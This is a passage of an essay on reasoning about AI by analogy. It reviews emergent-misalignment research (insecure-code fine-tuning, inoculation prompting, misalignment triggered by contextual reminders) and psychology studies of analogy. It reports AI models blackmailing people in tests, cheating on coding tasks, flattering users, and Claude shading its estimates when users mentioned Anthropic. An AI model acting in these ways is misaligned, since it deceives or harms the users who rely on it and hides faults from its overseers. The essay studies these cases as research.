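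The habit mapping therefore failed its test, although the effect is uneven. Most of the insecure-code model's answers were still harmless, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the strength of the effect varies a good deal from question to question.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds that it is very sensitive to minor details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign a model repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured misalignment rate for the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. So any one percentage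 is less reliable than the contrast between a model and its matched control.

### Permission during training

Betley's team also trained a model on the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The broad misalignment disappeared. This is surprising on a crude version of the habit mapping, because the model practiced writing exactly the same code.

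Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed a general method that works similarly. Chatbots often receive a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt in the training examples to request the unwanted behavior, then removed that prompt when they tested the model. In a toy case, they trained GPT-4.1 on math problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model to use both in conversation. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals.

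They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of examples from three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on a task's measure of success, and odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the model still learned the narrow behavior but gave harmful answers on other subjects much less often. A similar prompt that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect, so extra text alone wasn't enough.

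Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the method in its own training. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the company reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains the result with an analogy to children, who learn something different from bullying than from playing a bully in a school play.

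That analogy also yields a prediction. A child who has played a bully should behave normally once the play is over, whatever anyone then says about acting. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculated models, and models given other common fixes, on questions that contained a reminder of their training. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Fix | Ordinary questions | Questions with a reminder |
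|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% good conversation (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards (GPT-4o) | near zero | 0.41% |
| Asking for the insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% |

The reminder can be slight. In the first two rows, it was a request to format the answer like code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

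With inoculation, the training prompt can act as the reminder. Training on one dataset led GPT-4.1 to say its name was Hitler 31% of the time when questions used a certain format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated the model with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of the resulting models then gave that name in at most 1% of answers. When the same sentence appeared in the test, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the name at substantial rates, whereas a child in a school play would behave very differently. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only close copies of it brought the name back.

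These results also show that "narrow" has two meanings in the habit mapping. The bad behavior can be narrow in its *triggers*, since it may appear only after a mention of fish or code. Human habits often depend on surroundings too, so the mapping partly holds in this sense. But the behavior isn't narrow in *content*, because once triggered, the model gives harmful advice on subjects unrelated to fish or code. A prediction about narrow habits should specify which kind of narrowness is meant.

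Two features of Anthropic's training may explain its better results: its models learn from answers they have produced themselves, and they write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they repeated the prompt in the test, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, another language model, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the reasoning was included. However, the rate was still only 6.3% when they removed the text of the reasoning and left its empty markers, so much of the fall came from something other than the reasoning.

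*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers. It uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted trait, and pairs clean examples with other prompts, including unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. This trains the model to behave well after the kinds of prompts that would otherwise trigger bad behavior. The remedy comes from studying how the models fail, and the school play analogy would not have suggested it.

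### Forecasts and later explanations

Betley told Quanta Magazine that emergent misalignment was "a totally accidental finding". Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers who did not yet know the results to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and The Decoder reports that they rated the actual ones highly surprising. This suggests that few of them were confident enough in the character mapping to predict the result from it.

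*The persona selection model* later gave the best-developed version of that mapping. It proposes that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, from the text it first trains on, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. For example, code with security holes suggests a malicious Assistant if nobody asked for the holes, but an obliging one if the user did. The account fits emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, but its authors already knew about both.

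One critic argued that supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. If the model had stayed harmless, they could have said it had learned to imitate a careless programmer, since careless programmers greatly outnumber malicious ones. For illustration, suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious and always leaves security holes, while each of the others leaves them in a tenth of their code. One faulty answer raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%, three in a row raise it to about 50%, and thousands in a row would make it nearly certain. But if some programmers are so incompetent that they always leave holes, no number of faulty answers can distinguish them from the malicious ones, and the critic's objection still holds. Supporters reply that the holes in the training data look deliberate, and that the explanation only requires malice to become more common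 than in the original model.

This dispute is hard to settle in hindsight, so experiments designed to test an explanation are more useful. Tan and colleagues proposed that an inoculation prompt works by making the unwanted behavior less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. If so, even an arbitrary prompt should work once the model associates it with the behavior. They first taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the inoculation prompt. The Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish, but the Alice prompt had a much weaker effect than an explicit mention of capitals, so the results only partly supported the explanation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a further difficulty. In its tests of emergent misalignment, inoculation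 prompts often failed to make the original model misbehave, perhaps because it refused harmful instructions.

The strongest support for the character mapping comes from experiments that change the supposed cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that is present before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The paper also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects worsened broad misalignment. Under the habit mapping, we would expect several weak habits instead.

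Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. Researchers could therefore record their forecasts before fine-tuning starts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Emergent misalignment shows that one relation, that narrow practice produces narrow habits, doesn't carry over from people to AI within the stated range. It doesn't refute every comparison with human learning, since the character mapping is also based on people. Barnett and colleagues could still support their broader conclusion, that training gives developers roughly what they train for, with evidence that careful training on good examples works. But the result shows that a developer can get much more than the training examples contain.

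The failure doesn't prove the opposite conclusion either. In an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI and worked on the insecure-code experiments, suggests that training a model on a narrow kind of *good* behavior may also make it behave better in general. If so, the same failure of the habit mapping would be a good thing.

A defender of the habit mapping may prefer to change a correspondence and keep the relation. Perhaps fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is more like moving to a new country, which can change a person in many ways, than like practicing a task. This revision is legitimate, but the results that prompted it can't also test it. The revised mapping has to predict something new, such as how the spread depends on the number or variety of examples.

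### The charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues accused Yudkowsky and Soares of never taking this kind of risk. They argue that a theory of how training shapes motives should make predictions about present systems too, and that without them it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models that are so capable yet so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their views had been compatible with such models all along.

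Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from present systems. Their examples include models that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in test scenarios, models that cheated on coding tasks, and models that flattered users and fed their delusions. They also cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler". They say these examples fit a theory of "alien drives" and contradict the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the examples fit a theory of "human drives" better.

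The two sides are comparing the theory of alien drives with different rivals. Suppose that a case of blackmail has a probability of 0.4 if AI systems have alien drives, 0.4 if they have human drives and 0.05 if they are easy to make nice. The case then favors alien drives over easy niceness by eight to one, but doesn't distinguish alien drives from human ones. To separate those two, we would need behavior that no human character would show. Chatbots sometimes behave in unhuman ways, such as calling a correct sum incorrect and then contradicting themselves in the next line. *The persona selection model* attributes such cases to a model imitating a character badly, but that explanation could account for almost any unhuman behavior. Theories of human-like AI are therefore also open to the charge of unfalsifiability.

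One reply to the charge is that friendly behavior in present chatbots is weak evidence about their aims. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers trained the systems repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Their analogy leaves out an important difference, which is that we have long experience with people who bring cookies, and nobody produced the coworker by adjusting his brain until he looked generous.

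Still, weak evidence can add up. Suppose a system with good aims gives a friendly reply 99% of the time, and a system with bad aims, trained to sound friendly, does so 95% of the time. An unfriendly reply multiplies the odds of bad aims by 5, while a friendly one multiplies the odds of good aims by only about 1.04. If the replies were independent, about 39 friendly replies would cancel an unfriendly one, and millions would settle the question. But they aren't independent, because the same training shaped them all. If that training made a system with bad aims sound friendly in ordinary conversation, we would learn very little from another million ordinary conversations. Tests in unfamiliar situations are far more informative.

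Another reply is that the most important predictions concern systems able to resist control, and that waiting to test them could be fatal. That risk is a reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that the predictions are true.

The most useful reply is to find claims in the argument that researchers can test now. One is the claim in Bensinger's defense of the book that developers' fixes tend to hide bad tendencies without removing their causes. The results on conditional misalignment fit it well, because models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a reminder appeared. Barnett and colleagues discount misbehavior under exotic, hostile inputs, but some of these reminders were as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The support is limited, though, because the fixes reduced the harm even when a reminder was present. Researchers had also deliberately trained the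 models on bad examples, and earlier experiments had already found misalignment that depended on context, so this wasn't a clean forecast.

The objection that the book's argument is unfalsifiable therefore applies more to its final conclusion than to the steps leading up to it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of this objection by stating in advance which results, in systems that people can still control, would make them less confident.

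### When direct evidence should replace the analogy

Barnett and colleagues also object that accepting the evolution analogy means setting aside what people can observe. Millions of people use chatbots every day in situations that never appeared in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

Direct evidence should replace an analogy when it measures the same relation in systems within the range of the claim. Researchers have tested whether training GPT-4o on insecure code affects its other answers, so we no longer need an analogy with children to answer that question. The record of chatbots in everyday use is also direct evidence of how they behave there, and should outweigh any inference from evolution about that behavior. But as Yudkowsky and Soares reply, it is much less direct evidence about systems that could overpower people, because the record includes no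 such systems.

Extending results from present AI systems to future ones is itself an argument from analogy, with present systems as the source and future ones as the target. The two are much more alike than humans and networks, which strengthens the analogy, but even similar models can differ. The insecure-code data had a strong effect on GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. Anyone who had tested only the smaller model and extended the result to the larger one would have been wrong.

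Such an extension therefore needs the same six entries. For example, Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them. They expect this to continue. The causal link is that people notice a problem and can then correct it. The expected observation is that each generation will have fewer serious problems than the last. The link fails for any problem that stays hidden until an unforeseen reminder appears, so a fair test would have to look for hidden problems as well as count reported ones.

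The range also has to cover what people will use the systems for. According to Qureshi's summary, Evans sees the helpfulness of today's chatbots as a success for current methods, but thinks future systems will need to be far more reliable because people will trust them with more important decisions. His research has already found subtle failures. When he and his colleagues asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Such a small bias may do little harm in casual conversation, but it could do much more in a system that manages many people's savings.

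## Evidence on whether explicit mapping improves reasoning

Filling in a two-column table takes much longer than saying that AI is like a chimpanzee, so it matters whether the effort improves reasoning. Psychologists have run experiments on analogies for decades, but mostly with problems about tumors, electric circuits and business negotiations, so their results are only indirect evidence about arguments over AI.

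The experiments also measure different things. Gentner divides the use of an analogy into retrieval (finding a source), mapping (working out how it corresponds to the target) and evaluation (judging whether the conclusion is true). Something that helps with one step may not help with the others.

### Finding an analogy

A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor, but few people think of it.

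Gray and Holyoak, in a review of teaching by analogy, trace modern research on the subject to a 1980 study in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used the tumor problem. They gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down many roads at once to meet at the fortress. In one experiment, 27 students memorized this story and two irrelevant ones before seeing the tumor problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three did, and two of those gave an incomplete version and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

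The groups were small, but the pattern has held up. According to Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of the early experiments, about 10% of people succeeded without a story and 30% with one, and roughly another 50% succeeded after a hint. Bauernschmidt's replication, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that the hint helped.

The hint left out which story to use and what corresponded to what. Most students could work that out once they knew to look, so this research shows a failure to find the analogy and provides little evidence on whether writing out a mapping helps.

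People tend to find analogies that resemble the problem on the surface. In a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that Gentner describes, people had to argue for a course of action by comparing it with something else. Each situation resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also shared surface details with the film, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it shared only the underlying relations.

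Someone who hears the contraception argument doesn't have to find a source, because the speaker has supplied one. Finding a second source to test the argument against is harder. Dog breeding is a good candidate, but the listener may not think of it because a dog doesn't look much like a chatbot. Experts are better at finding analogies that share only relations, so it may help to ask a biologist or an economist for a rival case.

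### Stating the correspondences

For some problems, people need to know what corresponds to what, not just that an analogy exists. In 1974 Reed, Ernst and Banerji used two river-crossing puzzles with closely matching structures. Solving one helped people with the other only if the experimenters also described how the two corresponded. These puzzles take a series of moves, and people may struggle to hold both the moves and the correspondences in memory. Multi-step arguments about AI could be difficult for the same reason.

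A 1990 classroom study by Bean and colleagues, which Gray and Holyoak describe, supports the same conclusion. High school students learned about the parts of a cell by comparing it to a factory. One group got a picture, a written guide to the correspondences and direct instruction in them, for example that mitochondria correspond to the power plant because both supply energy. This group did better on a later test than students who had only the guide or who read a textbook chapter, so a list of correspondences alone may not be enough.

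Gray and Holyoak advise teachers to explain the source first, state the correspondences, and then point out where the analogy fails. They also warn that some studies found that analogies in teaching materials harmed weaker students. A reader who doesn't know how natural selection works may have the same trouble with a table that compares it to gradient descent.

### Comparing two sources

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to help students get more from a single story by asking some to summarize it and giving others a statement of its principle. Neither helped much. Giving students two analogous stories and asking how they were alike worked better. About 60% of students left the shared principle out of their descriptions entirely. Those who described it well were much more likely to solve the tumor problem afterwards, though they may have been better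 problem solvers to begin with.

Experiments on negotiation avoid that uncertainty by giving different instructions to otherwise similar groups. In a typical design, everyone reads two short cases that illustrate the same strategy, such as a contingent contract, in which two people who disagree about a future event make the terms depend on how it turns out. Half the participants compare the two and write down what the cases have in common, while the other half study each case separately. Everyone then negotiates a deal in a different setting.

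*Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) reports that business students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the negotiation strategy in them as students who got the same cases separately. *Learning and transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson) reports three later experiments in which people used the strategy more often when they had more help comparing the cases. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to get people to apply a relation to new cases.

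This supports using a second source alongside the first, such as dogs alongside humans. But the experimenters chose a strategy they already knew was good and measured whether people used it. If both cases had illustrated a bad strategy, comparing them might have taught it just as effectively.

### Electricity as water or as a crowd

In 1983, Gentner and a colleague used electric circuits to test whether the choice of source for an analogy changes the conclusions people reach. Many people picture current as water flowing through pipes, while others picture a crowd moving through passages. Each picture makes some circuits easier to understand, as the table shows. The table gives current relative to a circuit with one battery and one resistor.

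| Circuit | Current | Helpful picture |
|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in a row | Double | Two water tanks, one on top of the other, give twice the height and twice the pressure |
| Two batteries side by side | Same | Two tanks at the same level give the same height and the same pressure |
| Two resistors in a row | Half | The crowd has to pass through two gates, one after the other |
| Two resistors side by side | Double | Two gates next to each other let twice as many people through |

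The side-by-side circuits are hard because people tend to assume that more batteries always mean more current and more resistors always mean less. One student picturing water predicted that two resistors side by side would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, the student quickly worked out that twice as many people could get through two gates.

In the first experiment, 36 students answered questions about all four circuits and then described how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured water and understood how water behaves, and eight had consistently pictured moving objects. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the other group did the reverse. With only 15 people in the comparison, the statistical evidence was borderline.

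The second experiment assigned each of 18 people a picture instead of asking which they already used. The crowd group said 93% of the time that two resistors side by side would carry at least as much current as one, compared with 63% for the groups that learned about water. But on questions about side-by-side batteries, people who learned to picture batteries as water tanks were right 40% of the time, compared with 64% for the crowd group.

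The researchers found a likely reason when they asked about the water itself. The tank group answered only 35% of those questions correctly, so although the correspondences were fine, they had little correct knowledge to carry over. An argument about AI can fail in the same way if the writer is mistaken about evolution, and neither carefully pairing genomes with weights nor knowing networks well would reveal the mistake.

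### Who was George Bush?

Before and during the Persian Gulf War of 1991, American politicians compared Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, with Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, used a survey and an experiment to study how people filled in the rest of the comparison. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to a public dispute over an analogy about AI.

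People gave different answers, but each person's answers tended to be consistent with one another. Those who paired President Bush with Franklin Roosevelt usually paired the United States of 1991 with the United States of the Second World War, while those who paired him with Winston Churchill usually paired the United States with Britain. Pairing Bush with Churchill and the United States with its earlier self would break parallel connectivity, since Churchill didn't lead the United States.

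Someone who compares Saddam Hussein to Hitler can draw different inferences depending on whether they match the United States in the Gulf War to Britain or to the United States in the Second World War. Britain went to war in 1939 after Germany invaded Poland, so on that match the invasion of Kuwait looks like a familiar reason to fight. The United States entered the war two years later, after Japan had attacked it directly, and Iraq had not attacked the United States. Two people could agree that Saddam was like Hitler and still disagree about what followed, without noticing that they had different countries in mind.

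The same thing can happen with "training an AI is like evolution" if one person has gradient descent in mind and another has the market. Asking both to write down their pairings would quickly expose the disagreement but wouldn't settle it, because a consistent set of pairings can still be a poor guide to the target. Churchill and Roosevelt were equally consistent choices, but neither choice shows whether Saddam resembled Hitler in the ways that mattered.

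### Which inferences people carry over

In 1991 Catherine Clement and Gentner tested whether people favor connected facts. They gave people pairs of analogous passages in which two facts matched, but only one of the two facts also had a matching cause. People tended to judge that fact more important to the analogy. When they predicted something new about the target, they also favored the fact whose cause had a counterpart there. This is evidence that people use systematicity when they draw inferences.

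A 2008 study by Hee Seung Lee and Holyoak shows why the kind of connection matters. In outline, the source has two features that tend to produce an effect and one that tends to prevent it, and the effect occurs. One target shares all three features, while another shares only the two that tend to produce the effect. People judged the effect more likely in the second target, even though the first is more similar to the source.

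They were right, for the same reason that a warmer ancient Mars was a better place to look for life. The result also suggests that people can use a row marked PREVENT sensibly once they know it belongs in the table. Participants learned from the experiment's materials which features were causes and which were preventers, but people arguing about AI often disagree about exactly that. Lee and Holyoak's result gives no reason to think that a table would help two people agree on whether human feedback prevents bad aims or merely hides them.

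People can also carry over an inference that the target rules out. In another of the 1980 experiments, ten students read a version of the general's story in which he digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them then suggested operating on the patient, although surgery is impossible in the problem. Among students who read a different story or none, 43% suggested an operation. The experimenters counted every suggestion, including ones the students later rejected, so some of the eight may have noticed the error.

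Even a good analogy may narrow people's thinking. In an experiment with 143 students, those who read the original story about the general proposed an average of 1.17 solutions besides the one it suggested, compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. Of the students who read no story, 28% proposed making the healthy tissue more resistant to the rays or shielding it, compared with 2% of those who read the story.

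### Writing reasons can make a poor analogy look better

The experiments most directly relevant to judging an analogy are discouraging. In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) tested whether people judge analogies better after writing down their reasons. They used the stories about Karla the hawk and others built the same way.

In their second experiment, 128 people rated how sound the match was between the stories in each pair, from 1 to 5. A quarter rated each pair immediately after reading it, and a quarter did a crossword first. The others spent that time writing down either what they remembered of the first story or their reasons for the rating they were about to give. The table gives the average ratings.

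| What the two stories share | Immediately | After a crossword | After recalling the first story | After writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Plot only | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Characters only | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Separate actions only | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Writing reasons raised people's ratings of stories that merely looked alike but hardly changed their ratings of true analogies, in which only the plot matched. The gap between the two ratings was 0.8 or 1.1 points for people who wrote nothing and 0.4 for people who wrote reasons. In an earlier experiment with 72 people, ratings were also higher after writing, but people were only slightly worse at telling the two kinds of story apart, and that difference could have been chance. Sieck and colleagues describe that effect as small overall.

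What people wrote helps to explain this. In the first experiment, they mentioned an average of 45.7 similarities and only 7.1 differences across 12 pairs of stories. They mostly compared single actions, such as one character attacking another. They compared whole plots about once for every two pairs, and about three-quarters of those comparisons were vague, such as saying that the themes were the same. When they claimed that two stories shared a plot, they were wrong 42% of the time.

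Merely recalling the first story also seemed to raise the ratings, though less reliably in the second experiment. Spending time with an analogy may therefore make it seem sounder even when nobody has checked it. This could affect someone who has written many posts about evolution and AI.

But the participants in Sieck and colleagues' study had three minutes to write whatever they liked, without a mapping table. Nobody asked them for differences or for the cause connecting the shared features to a conclusion. A procedure that requires both targets the faults the study found. Sieck and colleagues suggest that more precise reasons might remove the problem, and they cite an experiment in which precise, abstract descriptions of a source made people much more likely to use it later. That experiment was about finding an analogy, so it doesn't show that precision improves judgment.

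Some evidence suggests that thinking longer can help with the pairing itself. Sieck and colleagues describe an experiment by Arthur Markman and Gentner in which people matched an object in one picture with an object in another. One candidate looked like the original, and another played the same role in the scene. People who had first rated how similar the two scenes were chose the object with the same role much more often. Comparing whole scenes improved the mapping, but writing free-form reasons weakened the judgment, so success at one stage doesn't establish success at another.

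### Language models as drafters and checkers

A language model can draft the correspondences, relations and missing rows directly from an ordinary paragraph, whereas the Structure-Mapping Engine needs a formal description of each side. This makes the table much less work to produce, but someone still has to check that the draft is right.

Early research on whether language models could reason by analogy gave conflicting results. According to Gentner, a 2023 study by Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did quite well on a range of analogy problems also given to people. In 2024 Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on similar problems, altered so that the answers would not be in the training data, and the models did substantially worse than people. Both models are now old, so neither result shows what current models can do.

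Lewis and Mitchell's method is still useful. The evolution argument and the standard replies to it are all over the internet, so a model could produce an excellent table for it largely from memory. A better test changes the facts of the source. For instance, one could describe an invented species whose members want only more descendants, and ask what the comparison now suggests about AI. A model that still concludes that trained systems will want something other than their reward is repeating the familiar argument without using the changed facts.

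Errors of other kinds would show up under different checks:

- *Extraction.* Ask the model to copy out the sentence that supports each row. A row with no sentence behind it may be a helpful guess about an unstated assumption, but the writer of the argument never claimed it.
- *Drifting correspondences.* Replace every name with a neutral label, such as P for natural selection and Q for reproductive success, and see whether each label still means one thing in every line.
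- *Missing differences.* Delete a causal step from the source. A good checker should report that the conclusion has lost its support.
- *Fitting the user.* Ask for the mapping twice, once as someone who accepts the conclusion and once as someone who rejects it. The correspondences shouldn't change.

The last check matters because models respond to what users reveal about themselves, as Claude did when users mentioned investing in Anthropic. Researchers could also give the model new pairs of the same kinds as Sieck's stories and count how often it claims a shared plot when the stories share only their characters. This test would have a human baseline.

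A model that passes all of these checks can draft a consistent mapping and find gaps in one, but it may still be wrong about whether the causal relation holds in AI training. A second model trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

### What the table costs

The most obvious drawback of explicit mapping is the time it takes. The comparison between a worker and a robot needed ten rows, and several entries in the last column needed their own argument. That effort would be wasted on a casual remark meant to explain an idea. It makes more sense when a conclusion about policy or research depends on the comparison.

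*False precision* is harder to notice, because a table gives every row a definite label even where the distinction is unclear. Sieck and colleagues had two people sort written comparisons by whether they concerned objects, single relations or relations between relations. The raters agreed on 70% of the comparisons in the first experiment and 84% in the second, even though they had written definitions with examples. Two careful people filling in a table about AI could easily disagree as often. Having them fill it in separately and publishing both versions would be informative, since the rows on which they differ probably need the most work.

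A table can also fit a conclusion its writer already holds. In *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping*, Spellman and Holyoak (1996) asked people to pair up the elements of two situations whose structure left some pairings open. People's goals influenced the pairings they chose. That is reasonable when solving a problem, because the goal shows which relations matter. But in a dispute the goal may be to win, and the writer can choose whichever open pairing suits their side. Consistency checks won't catch this, because the convenient pairing can be as consistent as the alternative.

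Someone who expects disaster from AI and someone who doesn't could both follow every rule of structure-mapping and produce tables with opposite conclusions. If they exchanged tables before arguing, each would at least see which pairings the other had left open and how they had filled them.
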